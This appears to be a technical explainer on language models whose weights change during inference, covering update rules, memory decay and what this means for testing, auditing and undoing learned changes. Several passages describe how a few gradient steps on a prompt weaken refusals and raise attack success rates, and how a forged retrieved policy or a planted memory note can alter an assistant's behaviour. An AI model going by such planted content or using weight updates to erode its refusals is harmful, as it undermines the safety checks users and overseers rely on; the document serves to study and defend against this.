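# Safety and auditability of models that change their weights during inference

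## Models whose weights change as they run

A language model computes its answers from its weights, the numbers set during training. These usually stay fixed afterwards, but some models change part of their weights while they process text, so their behaviour depends on the text they have already processed as well as on their training. This lets them retain information from very long inputs with little computation. It also means that the model answering a user an hour into a session differs slightly from the one the developer tested before release.

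A model that changes its weights as it runs can give two users different answers to the same question, even if both sessions start with identical weights. Suppose one user opens a session with a long tenancy agreement that sets a notice period of 30 days, and another opens with one that sets 90. Many pages later, when the agreement is no longer in the text the model can look back at, both users ask how long the notice period is. The model tells the first user 30 days and the second 90, because it overwrote a small set of its weights while reading each agreement. Its designers intended this, but the same mechanism could also change how readily the model refuses a dangerous request.

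A model's slow weights are the numbers set in training and left unchanged in normal use. Its fast weights are the numbers it rewrites as it processes input. Fast weights change at every step of the input and slow weights only during training, according to *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025), which traces the term "fast weights" to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992. *TTT in VLA Models* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot control, points out that "fast" and "slow" describe how the weights change, not the size of the steps. The slow weights and the current fast weights together form the effective parameters, which determine the next output.

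An update rule turns the current fast weights and a new input into the next fast weights. Each change is called a write, and the contents of the fast weights at a given moment are called the memory state. Training sets the rule, which stays the same in use, but the slow weights often compute from each input how strongly that input changes the fast weights. In the robot models of Zhou and colleagues, for example, only a small two-layer network inside each added layer holds fast weights. Slow weights select what goes into that network and what comes out.

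### The gated delta rule

One update rule of this kind already runs in released models. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced it as the gated delta rule. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the slow weights produce three lists of numbers: a key k_t, which works as an address, a value v_t, the content to store at that address, and a query q_t, the address to read from. The memory is a matrix S. The rule and the readout are:

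S_t = a_t S_(t-1)(I - b_t k_t k_t^T) + b_t v_t k_t^T

o_t = S_t q_t

S_(t-1) is the memory before token t, and S_t is the memory after it. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so v_t k_t^T is a matrix. Multiplying this matrix by a query equal to the key gives v_t, if the key has length one. The writing strength b_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old content at the key is replaced by the new value. The gate a_t, also between 0 and 1, shrinks everything already in the memory. The result o_t goes to the rest of the network.

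For example, suppose a memory stores 5 at address A and 3 at a separate address B. A token arrives with key A, value 8, writing strength 0.5 and gate 0.9. The rule first removes half of the 5, which leaves 2.5 at A. The gate then multiplies both stored numbers by 0.9, which leaves 2.25 at A and 2.7 at B. Finally, the rule adds half of 8 at A. A query for A now returns 6.25, and a query for B returns 2.7 because the gate shrinks the contents of both addresses, even though the token's key is A.

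Older designs did only part of this. Plain linear attention adds each new value to the old ones, so in the example A would hold 13. Mamba2, a related design, has the gate but cannot remove the value at a single key. DeltaNet can replace the value at one key but cannot quickly clear the rest. Yang and colleagues combined the two because a matrix has limited room. It can hold only as many fully separate keys as the keys have dimensions, and past that limit stored items begin to interfere with one another. The gate empties the memory when it is near zero, as at a change of subject, and preserves it when near one.

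The rule can also be read as a step of gradient descent, which is why researchers speak of weights and training. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, measures an error and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Let the error be half the squared distance between S k_t, which the memory returns for the key, and v_t, which it should return. The gradient of that error with respect to S is (S k_t - v_t)k_t^T. Subtracting b_t times this gradient from S gives S(I - b_t k_t k_t^T) + b_t v_t k_t^T, which is the rule above without its gate. A layer of this type therefore takes one small training step for every token it reads, with the user's text as the training data.

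### Memories that are themselves small networks

A matrix can only store linear relations between keys and values. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, put a small machine-learning model in its place and named the result a test-time training (TTT) layer. The memory state is now W, the weights of that inner model. For each token, the slow weights again produce a key, a value and a query. The inner model tries to predict the value from the key, and the layer takes a gradient step on the squared error:

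W_t = W_(t-1) - η ∇ℓ(W_(t-1); x_t)

Here x_t is the token, ℓ the error, ∇ℓ its gradient and η the step size. The layer then feeds the query to the updated inner model and passes on the output. Sun and colleagues distinguish an inner loop, which trains W on each sequence, from an outer loop, which trains everything else in the ordinary way. The outer loop backpropagates through the inner updates, so it trains the slow weights to make those updates useful for predicting text.

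TTT-Linear uses a linear inner model, and TTT-MLP uses a two-layer network. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) shows that TTT-Linear's basic update is exactly the delta rule, so the research designs belong to the same family as the layers in released models. In tests on long texts, both TTT models kept improving their predictions as the context grew, while Mamba, a recurrent model, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens. Better prediction over long contexts is the main reason to accept a memory that is harder to follow.

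Titans, a design from Google Research, adds two things to the gradient step. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, treat the gradient as a measure of surprise: a token for which the memory predicts the wrong value produces a large gradient and so a large write. But the gradient can shrink soon after a surprising passage begins, and the details that follow would then leave little trace. Titans therefore carries some surprise forward, and it adds a forgetting term:

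W_t = (1 - c_t) W_(t-1) + u_t

u_t = h_t u_(t-1) - r_t ∇ℓ(W_(t-1); x_t)

The term u_t is the running surprise, written S in the original notation. The factor h_t sets how much earlier surprise persists, r_t sets how much the current token contributes, and c_t sets how much of the old memory disappears. All three depend on the input. Anyone saving or inspecting such a memory needs u as well as W, because two sessions with the same W but different values of u will diverge at the next token.

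Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans handles contexts of more than two million tokens and finds facts hidden in them more accurately than the models they compared it with. Their largest model had 760 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They released no code with the paper, and *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, reports that several design choices were described too loosely for others to reproduce the results easily.

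### Three families and where they stand

Systems that change their weights in use differ most in which numbers they rewrite and in when the change ends.

| Family | What input rewrites | When the change normally ends | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory layers | A matrix or small network that training prepared for rewriting | At the end of the sequence | Matrix memories in released models; TTT layers and Titans in research |
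| Per-prompt and session updates | An added adapter or the model's ordinary weights | After the answer, or at the end of the session | Research, though commercial fine-tuning services supply the means |
| Lasting updates | Weights that also serve later sessions or other users | At no set point | Familiar from older online learners such as spam filters; no part of the Qwen3.5 design |

Memory layers reached large released models through Alibaba's Qwen model family. *Qwen3.5* (Marie, 2026) traces Gated DeltaNet from Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model released in 2025, to the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. Qwen's model card for the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lists 40 layers in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. The card for the 397-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern over 60 layers, so 45 of them rewrite a memory.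 Each of those 45 layers has 64 value heads (units that work in parallel) with a dimension of 128. If every value head keeps its own 128-by-128 matrix, the rewritable part contains about 47 million numbers, compared with 397 billion trained parameters.

That part is small, but a lot of text can pass through it. The hosted version accepts a context of one million tokens, according to Hugging Face's overview *Qwen3.5*, which also shows how much other developers' attention designs differed at the time. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) recorded memory states inside the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and described one matrix-shaped write per token, in a notation that transposes the matrix. An undated third-party diagram, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*, shows Gated DeltaNet in 30 of 40 layers, so this later model probably keeps the design.

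Language models with a network as their memory remain at research scale. Sun and colleagues' largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, and in October 2026 Loo and colleagues were still using models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters to study ways to make the updates run faster. Results outside language are mixed. In *Decision Titan*, Waide and Lieck (2026) trained a Titans-style model to remember instructions in simulated mazes over spans 20 times its attention window. Zhou and colleagues gave robots a TTT memory of human demonstrations but found no consistent benefit, as the robots still favoured cups at fixed positions.

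In these designs, the memory is reset for each sequence. Loo and colleagues set the changeable part to zero, while Zhou and colleagues return it to a starting state learned in training. *ATLAS* (2025) calls this "test time memorization" rather than "test-time training" because nothing carries over once the memory is cleared. That is fair when the memory is cleared, but the software around the model does the clearing, and the update rule does not require it. An operator who saved S at the end of one conversation and loaded it at the start of the next would make the memory persist without changing any slow weights.

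Per-prompt updates work even on models that were not designed to change their weights. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Before it answers, the model takes a handful of gradient steps on the prompt or on a few related examples. It generates its answer with the changed weights, then returns to the original ones. A session adapter works the same way over a whole session, using a small set of added weights that the system discards when the session ends. Antonelli and colleagues also ran per-prompt training on a 120-billion-parameter model through a commercial fine-tuning service, so a customer can set up the method even if no provider offers it as a product.

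Lasting updates have no such return point. They also allow one user's input to affect the next user's answer before any test takes place. In the more common practice of retraining a model on collected conversations and releasing a new version, the developer can test that version before anyone uses it.

### Safety training, adapters and the measure of harm

In the later stages of training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, constitutional AI uses written principles to criticise and improve answers, and direct preference optimisation adjusts the weights using pairs of better and worse answers. Antonelli and colleagues note that all of these methods leave their result in the weights. Some providers add filters outside the model, but the model's tendency to refuse is spread across the same slow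 weights that store its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry.

The families in the table affect that pattern in different ways. A memory layer leaves the slow weights intact but changes their inputs. A per-prompt update to the ordinary weights changes the same weights that encode the refusals. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind of adapter, falls in between. It leaves a weight matrix W untouched and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has only 65,536. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly, but while it is in place the layer uses W + BA, and safety training shaped only W.

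Researchers usually measure the effect on refusals by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Antonelli and colleagues gave each model 50 harmful requests, drew ten answers per request and had a second language model judge whether each answer fulfilled the request. Besides the average, they report ASR@10, which counts a request if any of its ten answers is harmful. ASR@10 can be much higher than the average. If five of the 50 requests each yield one harmful answer in ten, the average ASR is 1% and ASR@10 is 10%. ASR@10 is the stricter measure and is suitable when an attacker can repeat a request.

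Weight updates also make attack success rate (ASR) harder to measure. A model trained too much on a single prompt may produce garbled text that the judge mistakes for compliance. Antonelli and colleagues found that this error inflated ASR by up to 13 percentage points, and corrected for it by counting invalid answers as safe. With that correction, ASR@10 for Llama3 8B, an open model from Meta, rose from 2% to 24% (from 1 request in 50 to 12) after two gradient steps on only the text of each request.

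### What assurance has to deliver

Assurance gives people outside the development team good reason to rely on a system. For a model whose weights change as it runs, assurance consists of predicting what the model will do, explaining afterwards why it did something, and correcting it when it goes wrong.

The first problem is that the model's behavior becomes harder to predict. A test before release examines the effective parameters at one moment, usually before any user's input has changed them. To rely on the result later, a developer needs some reason to think it also holds for the states that users' inputs will produce. Testing can also change the state being tested. Young made a fresh copy of the memory for each experimental condition because Qwen3.5's layers overwrite their state in place, so one condition would otherwise have affected the next.

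Explanation looks easier, since the update rule is fixed. An investigator who has the slow weights, the starting state and the interaction history (the ordered inputs and outputs of the session) can in principle reproduce the memory by replaying the session. In practice, the replay can be inexact. For example, the ParaTTT software of Loo and colleagues uses an approximate update when it reads a prompt and the exact one when it generates text, so feeding a whole conversation back in as a single prompt can produce a slightly different state. Investigators can avoid this problem if a snapshot, a copy of the memory state, was saved at the time.

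Some families of these models are easier to correct than others. An operator can remove an unwanted change by clearing a memory layer, deleting an adapter or reloading the original weights. Correction is harder when a model accumulates lasting updates from many users, because restoring the release version discards everything useful the model has learned since. Removing one user's contribution is harder still, because every later update started from weights that this contribution had already altered.

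## Context, memory state and weights compared

Any language model's answers depend on the text that came before them. For example, a model with frozen weights will give two users different notice periods if they paste in different tenancy agreements. Weight updates during use therefore raise few new safety questions if they only change a memory that the software clears after each session, but they do raise new ones if they change the ordinary weights or outlast the session.

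### The fixed-program argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. The developer fixes the starting weights and the update rule before release.
2. Given those, past input alone determines the memory state.
3. Every output is therefore a fixed function of the interaction history.
4. The same is true of a model with frozen weights and a context window, the stretch of text it can look back at.
5. So updates during use change nothing that matters for safety. The developer releases one program, and testers have to find out what it does with long inputs, as they did before.

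The first three steps are easy to write down. Let U be the update rule, R the readout, s_0 the starting state and x_1, x_2 and so on the inputs:

s_t = U(s_(t-1), x_t)

y_t = R(s_t)

The second output is y_2 = R(U(U(s_0, x_1), x_2)), where only the inputs x_1 and x_2 can vary. *Repeat After Me* (2024), which compares recurrent models with transformers (models built on attention), defines a class of recurrent models this way. Models usually pick their words partly at random, but the random numbers can count as further inputs.

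*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. In principle, then, freezing that transformer's weights does not limit what a prompt can make it compute. This makes the comparison with ordinary prompts look even closer.

The other result shows that reading a context is equivalent to a small weight change. In a transformer, an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes a vector to a small network, whose first step multiplies the vector by a weight matrix W. Let a be the vector for the current token without the context, and a' the vector with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the model would give the same output without the context if W became W + M, where

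M = W(a' - a)a^T / |a|^2

This works because Ma equals W(a' - a), which is what the context added. For example, let W be the identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and a' = (1, 1). Then M is zero except for a 1 in the second row and first column, and (W + M)a gives (1, 1). M is always the product of a column vector and a row vector, like the term that a gated delta layer adds for each token. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the two computations agreed to within about a millionth.

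Frozen models do have a version of the same problem, as the fixed-program argument holds. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) notes that long conversations can already weaken both the abilities and the refusals of models whose weights never change. It describes all such systems, frozen or not, as having an internal state that may include earlier text, stored memories and weights. But it concludes that testing has to change for all of them, which contradicts the reassurance the fixed-program argument seems to offer.

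### What the argument leaves out

Calling a system a fixed program does not show whether a test on one set of inputs is evidence about its behaviour after a different set. A training script with fixed starting weights and a fixed random seed is also a fixed program, with its training data as a very long input, but no one would accept a test of the untrained network as evidence about the trained one.

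The equivalence between contexts and weight changes is also limited. M depends on a, so the model would need a different M for each token it processes. Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed weight change cannot, in general, represent a context exactly. They could approximate one by fitting a matrix to as many as 100 sample queries, but they tested this only on a one-layer transformer doing linear regression. The model also never writes M anywhere, so text stops having an effect once it leaves the context, whereas a real write stays in the memory after the text is gone.

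Although a context can be converted into an equivalent weight change, some weight changes have no equivalent context. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer and a set of two training examples that the transformer can reproduce if its weights are adjusted, but not with any prompt, however long.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) give a more intuitive case in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, with a new randomly biased coin for each sequence. The right prompt could specialise a network to a coin with a 20% chance of heads, but no prompt could specialise it to an even mixture of two coins with 20% and 80% chances of heads. A series of flips is evidence about one coin, so a longer series narrows the prediction towards a single bias and cannot leave it split between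 two. Changing the weights could produce the split, because it alters how the network updates its state and how it turns that state into a prediction.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that text prompts of practical length cannot make a transformer with fixed weights solve every task. This is consistent with the proof that prompting can compute anything, because that proof concerns a transformer built for the purpose. The paper also shows that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Even for a frozen model, then, a failed search for a harmful prompt does not show that none exists. Once the weights can change, the tester must also consider behaviour that no prompt would have revealed beforehand.

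These proofs and coin-flip experiments are weak evidence of how often this happens in large models. Antonelli and colleagues' test of Llama3 8B is better evidence. Two gradient steps on the ordinary weights made the model comply with far more harmful requests, even though the text of the requests was unchanged. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that there is no firewall between "safety weights" and "capability weights".

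A memory layer leaves the ordinary weights alone, so it is closer to a prompt, but only if its state comes entirely from text. Genewein and colleagues also tried "soft" prompts, lists of numbers that match no word in the vocabulary, and found that these could steer a network much more effectively than any text of the same length. A memory state that someone edits directly, or copies from another model, might likewise have effects that no conversation could produce, which would make the second step of the argument false.

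#### When the original text is gone

A transformer keeps a key and a value for every token in its context, so its stored state grows with the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different texts produce different internal activations in transformers, and give a method for reconstructing the exact text from those activations. They found no two texts with the same activations in billions of comparisons across six models.

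Recurrent layers replace this growing store with a state of fixed size. The cost of each new token then no longer depends on the length of the context, as *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) explains, but the layer has to lose information eventually. *Repeat After Me* proves that a recurrent model cannot copy its input back unless its state grows in proportion to the input. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) proves a similar limit for looking up a stored value by its key. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives a formula for the largest number n of key-value pairs that a model can recall:

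n ≤ B / ((1 - e) log2 V - 1)

B is the size of the state in bits, e the permitted error rate and V the number of possible values. With 1,024 possible values and a 10% error rate, the denominator is 8, so a state of 8,000 bits can hold at most 1,000 pairs.

The loss can be less severe than these limits suggest. At 16 bits each, the roughly 47 million rewritable numbers in the largest Qwen3.5 model could in principle store about 42 million tokens of at most 18 bits each, far more than its context holds. In practice the memories lose detail much sooner, because keys interfere with one another and the gates shrink the stored values. Unlike a model with only recurrent layers, Qwen3.5 also has ordinary attention layers, which can still access the text while it remains in the context.

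Losing the original text makes an investigation harder. Many histories can lead to nearly the same state, so someone who finds a harmful state may be unable to tell which input caused it. But this can also reduce the testing needed, because a purely recurrent model will behave identically after two histories that produce exactly the same state, so one test covers both.

Text-based systems lose information too. When a coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks over many steps) reaches its context limit, its software often replaces the record of hours of work in the context with a summary of a few thousand tokens. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* calls this compaction. A person can at least read the summary and compare it with the full transcript.

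#### When the effect outlives the session

If a model has only a context window, anyone with the transcript has the whole input. If its memory persists, the input also includes earlier sessions, and if several users share that memory, it includes other people's conversations. The system is still formally a fixed program, but the current user cannot see most of what it is responding to, and no tester can try a representative sample of such inputs. In the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan warns that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static base model. When updates persist, testers can keep that assumption only by treating months of use by many people as one prompt.

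### Three levels of continual learning

Continual learning is the general name for a system that keeps adapting after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues divide it into three levels, according to what stores the adaptation:

- **In-context (CL1).** Information builds up over a single session and disappears when the session ends. An ordinary chat with several turns is an example.
- **Storage-based (CL2).** The system writes to an external store and can read from it in later sessions, while the weights stay fixed. Chatbot memory features and searchable document collections belong here.
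- **Parameter-based (CL3).** Experience during use changes the system's own parameters, and the change persists across sessions.

A system can combine all three levels. The second and third can work separately for each user or feed into one central system. The scheme leaves out new versions released by a developer and one-off fine-tuning by a customer, because neither makes the system adapt continuously by itself.

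Memory layers are hard to classify in this scheme. The project page by Pacchiardi and colleagues lists test-time training (TTT) as an example of CL3, but CL3 requires changes to persist, and a TTT layer that resets after each sequence does not meet that requirement. It changes parameters, as in CL3, but the change lasts only as long as in CL1. A session adapter is hard to classify for the same reason. These systems are easier to compare when how long a change lasts is considered separately from what it changes.

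### Five properties

The table compares five places where a system can keep what it has learned from a user. The entries describe normal practice, but the software around a model can change some of them.

| Where the change is kept | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches | How large it can grow | Can a person read it? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until the session ends or the text drops out | One session | Up to the window's limit | Yes | Yes, by removing the text and recomputing |
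| Text memory file | Until someone deletes it, even across model versions | Every session that loads the file | Up to the share of the context window it can use | Yes, though its effect may be unclear | Yes, if no copies or summaries remain |
| Recurrent state | Until reset, usually at the end of the sequence | One session, unless software copies the state | Fixed number of entries, but their values can grow in some designs | Not directly | As a whole, by a reset; one item at a time, often not |
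| Session adapter | Until the session ends | One session | Fixed number of entries, with values limited by the training settings | Not directly | As a whole, by deleting it |
| Shared weight updates | No set end | Every user of the updated model | Potentially all the weights, with no built-in limit on total change | Not directly | Only by returning to an earlier version |

A text memory may outlast the model weights that testers examined. *When Memories Get Good* describes a hypothetical model that needs half of its one-million-token context for each task. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of notes per task and does ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. A successor model could then inherit the notes and compress them.

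The size of a recurrent state can mean the number of entries in its matrix, which is fixed, or the magnitude of those entries, which can grow. *FG²-GDN* (2026) notes that their overall magnitude can increase without limit in plain linear attention, which only adds to the state. A gate or a correcting rule such as the delta rule restrains this growth. The same distinction matters for an adapter, since a small number of entries can still have a large effect if training makes their values large enough.

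Two distinctions help sort these systems by risk. An update is bounded if it cannot take the system arbitrarily far from the version testers examined. It is legible if a person can read what the system has learned, and opaque otherwise. Both properties are matters of degree. A short memory file that loads into a frozen model is fairly bounded and legible, because a monitor can search it for worrying content and deleting it restores the tested model. Shared updates to ordinary weights are unbounded and opaque unless the developer adds limits and tools for reading them. If many users share an opaque memory, a bad change can also spread before anyone notices it.

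A recurrent state that resets after each session falls between these cases. It is opaque, but its size and lifetime are limited. A small change to it may still be enough to make a model comply with a harmful request, just as a single sentence of text can change an answer completely. Although text is legible, a reviewer can read "this user tests security systems for a living" in a memory file without knowing how many more hacking requests the model will now accept. Text files are also easier to copy than weights, so a harmful note could spread quickly between systems that share files.

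### Can anyone delete what a model has learned?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes between harmful documents that a system retrieves and harmful patterns it has learned in its weights. An operator can delete a harmful document, but removing a learned pattern requires precise changes to the weights, and no one knows how to make those changes reliably.

A document can still affect a model after it is deleted. Suppose an assistant retrieves a forged policy that tells it to approve refunds without checks. Deleting the policy stops future retrievals, but sessions that have already loaded it still have it in their context. If the assistant wrote "refunds need no checks" in a memory file, that note also remains. If the model has recurrent layers, the policy has also changed the memory state. The operator has to find and clear the affected contexts, notes and memory states.

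If a learned pattern exists only in a recurrent state or a session adapter, the operator can remove it completely with a reset, without having to find or understand it. The reset also erases everything else the system learned in that session. After a ten-minute chat, almost nothing is lost, but an agent that has worked on a project for a week may lose the week's work.

Removing one item and keeping the rest is the difficult case. In the earlier example of a gated delta memory, address A held 5, and a write with value 8, writing strength 0.5 and gate 0.9 changed it to 6.25. Someone who knows those settings can recover the 5 by subtracting 4 (0.5 × 8), dividing by 0.9 and then dividing by 0.5. But with a writing strength of 1, A would hold 8 whatever it had held before, and no calculation could recover the 5. Even when every write is reversible, any later writes must be reversed first, and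 rounding errors grow in the process. Later writes may also depend on the one being removed, because the model computed them from outputs which that write had influenced.

A more reliable method is to restore a snapshot from before the harmful input and replay the rest of the session without it. The replay still does not show exactly what would have happened otherwise, because the user's later messages responded to answers that the harmful input had affected.

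For lasting updates to shared weights, the Oxford claim largely holds. Restoring an earlier version loses everything learned since. The alternative is to replay the later updates without the harmful ones, which requires a complete record of the updates, enough computing power to repeat the training, and knowledge of which updates to leave out. Identifying the harmful updates may be possible after a single attack, but if a pattern built up gradually from thousands of ordinary conversations, there may be no obvious version to restore and no particular input to remove.

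## How long one input keeps its effect

Some effects that an operator might want to undo fade on their own. A gated memory loses part of its contents at every token, so a user's sentence eventually stops affecting that layer. How long this takes depends on the gate, on what the layer writes afterwards, and on whether the sentence has already changed something more durable, such as the model's own answers.

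### Decay inside one layer

Suppose two runs of the same gated delta layer differ in a single write and receive identical input afterwards. Let D_t be the difference between their memories after token t. Both runs add the same new term, b_t v_t k_t^T, which cancels in the subtraction and leaves:

D_t = a_t D_(t-1)(I - b_t k_t k_t^T)

The gate a_t shrinks the whole difference, while the bracket shrinks only the part stored under the new key and leaves everything at right angles to that key unchanged. If keys have length one and b_t lies between 0 and 1, neither factor can enlarge D, so the effect of a write within one layer cannot grow as long as the later inputs to that layer are the same.

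If no later key overlaps with the original one, only the gate determines how quickly the effect fades. With a constant gate a, a fraction a^n of the effect remains after n tokens, so the half-life is ln 0.5 / ln a, or about 69 tokens at a gate of 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. The effect falls to 1% after about 460 and 4,600 tokens, respectively. A half-life is only an average, because real gates vary with the text and a single gate of 0.01 removes 99% of the memory at once.

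*GateSight* (Li, Lou and Li, 2026) measured these half-lives in Qwen3.8-27B, a later Qwen model with 48 Gated DeltaNet layers of 48 heads each. It averaged the logarithm of each head's gate over 2,428 documents. The median half-life was about 24 tokens, but 293 of the 2,304 heads had half-lives of 1,000 tokens or more. The documents were only 750 to 1,250 tokens long, so the longest half-lives are extrapolations. The calculation also leaves out what later keys erase.

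The slow heads were nearly the same in every document. The weights alone predicted most of the ranking, so a developer could identify the long-lasting parts of the memory before release. Heads can divide into fast and slow without anyone designing them to. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model with 15 identically built heads. After training, a write took 1 to 3 tokens to fall to 37% of its size in six of the heads, and 5 to 322 tokens in the other nine.

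Designers may also want some of the memory to last much longer. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) argues that the contents of a state space model's memory either fade exponentially or blend together until they are hard to tell apart. Its remedy fixes one channel's decay factor at one and another's at zero. A write to the first channel does not decay and stays until a reset.

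### Interference between writes

A write can also lose its effect because a later write uses a similar key. Let the memory be a single row, S = (1, 0), so that the query (1, 0) returns 1. A token then writes the value 0 under the key (0.6, 0.8), with b = 1 and no decay. The memory currently returns 0.6 for that key, so the rule subtracts 0.6 times the key:

S = (1, 0) - 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)

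The new key, (0.6, 0.8), now correctly returns 0. But the query (1, 0) returns 0.64 instead of 1, although nothing later was written under that key. The result for the query (0, 1) has gone from 0 to -0.48, although nothing was ever written under that key. Writing the value 1 under (1, 0) again makes that query return 1, but (0.6, 0.8) then returns 0.216 instead of 0.

In general, a write of strength b removes a share b × c² of what the memory holds under an older key, where c is the overlap between the two keys. Here b is 1 and c is 0.6, so the loss is 36%. If later keys pointed in random directions in 128 dimensions, c² would average 1/128, and full-strength writes would halve an old association in about 88 tokens, even with the gate at one. Trained keys are not random, so actual losses may be smaller or larger.

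These losses accumulate gradually. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* reports that accuracy fell smoothly as small models had to remember more key-value pairs. In a test on ordinary text, models predicted rare words that had appeared earlier after the same preceding word. The gap between recurrent and attention models widened with distance from the earlier mention. When that mention was at least 512 tokens back, the recurrent models gave the right word roughly half the probability that the attention model gave it.

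Yang and colleagues tested recall by hiding an item in a long text and asking 1.3-billion-parameter models to find it. Gated DeltaNet found a hidden number 99.8% of the time in texts of 2,000 tokens, 92.2% at 4,000 and 29.6% at 8,000. When the hidden item was a long identifier, its accuracy had fallen to 27.6% by 4,000 tokens.

Worst-case recall errors can be much larger than average ones. According to *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026), every stored fact that does not match the query adds a small error to the answer. These errors partly cancel, so the total typically grows with the square root of the number of facts. In the worst case, none of them cancel and the total grows in proportion to the number of facts. With 100 facts, the total would be about 10 units of error in the typical case and 100 in the worst case. A test with random facts measures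 the typical case, so it may not predict the error on text that someone chose to cause interference.

Repetition strengthens a memory in the same gradual way. Song and Chen (2026), in *One Token, Many Lessons*, calculate that a write multiplies the error for its own key by 1 - b|k|², where |k| is the length of the key. With b = 0.5 and a key of length one, three identical writes reduce the error to an eighth of its original size. A single word can also contribute to several writes, because these layers usually mix each token with the previous three before computing keys and values.

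### How an effect outlasts the decay

The half-life calculation assumes that both runs receive the same input after the write. That assumption soon fails in a complete model, because a changed memory changes the layer's output, which is the input to the next layer. The next layer's keys, values, gates and writing strengths all change slightly, so the new terms no longer cancel.

A write that decays quickly in one layer can have a longer-lasting effect in another. After 240 tokens, a head with a half-life of 24 tokens retains about 0.1% of a write. A head in a later layer with a half-life of 1,000 tokens retains about 85% of what it initially stored as a result of that write. The effect can last even longer in hybrid models, which combine recurrent and attention layers. Their attention layers store keys and values computed from activations that the recurrent layers have already altered, and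 these keys and values do not decay while the token stays in the context.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers of hybrid models also construct the query that the attention layers use for retrieval. A small change in a recurrent memory could therefore make an attention layer retrieve a different passage from the same text.

An input's effect can last for the rest of a session if it changes the output text. Suppose a coding agent is almost equally likely to choose either of two software libraries, and an early remark from the user leads it to choose one. The agent writes the library's name, the name returns as input, and every later line of code depends on it. This remains true even if the remark's trace in the memory soon vanishes. If the remark never changes which words the agent chooses, its effect may disappear without anyone seeing it.

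Young derived a formula for the first part of this process, the effect of a state change on the next word. Let a small change add e u w^T to the memory, where w is the key direction, u the content and e the size. Let q be a later query, G the product of the gates in between, and z the vector that the model uses to score a particular word. The word's score then changes by approximately:

e × G × (w·q) × (u·z)

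A change therefore matters if the gates have preserved it, a later query reads its address and its content favours that word. On one head of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the formula explained 98% of the variation in the measured effects. But Young fitted G separately for each prompt, which makes a close match easier. When he used the formula to choose single edits, it predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 84.6% of trials but predicted its size poorly. It failed altogether at the layer he tested in the 4-billion-parameter model.

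Even so, small changes could alter the text. Young selected words that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th as the next word. Enlarged writes at three successive positions made the selected word appear in every 20-token continuation, up from a third of them. The word had to rank first only once, because from then on it was part of the input.

### Updates by gradient descent

A gradient step on the model's ordinary weights has no gate, so its effect remains until later updates cancel it or the software restores the old weights. It can also affect answers to unrelated questions. Let W be the weights, M the change that an update makes to them, and p(W) the probability of some other answer. For a small change:

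log p(W + M) ≈ log p(W) + ⟨M, ∇log p(W)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The gradient ∇log p(W) gives the direction in weight space that would make the answer more likely. If the update is one plain gradient step that makes a text x more likely, with step size η, then M = η ∇log P(x), and the change in log p is approximately:

η ⟨∇log P(x), ∇log p(W)⟩

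Training on x thus raises the probability of the other answer if the two gradients point in similar directions and lowers it if they point in opposite ones, even when x and the answer concern different subjects. In a model with two weights, let the gradient for x be (3, 1) and the step size 0.01, which gives M = (0.03, 0.01). An answer with gradient (2, -1) gains 0.05 in log probability, which raises a probability of 2% to about 2.1%. The probability of an answer with gradient (-1, 3) doesn't change, because the contributions from the two weights cancel.

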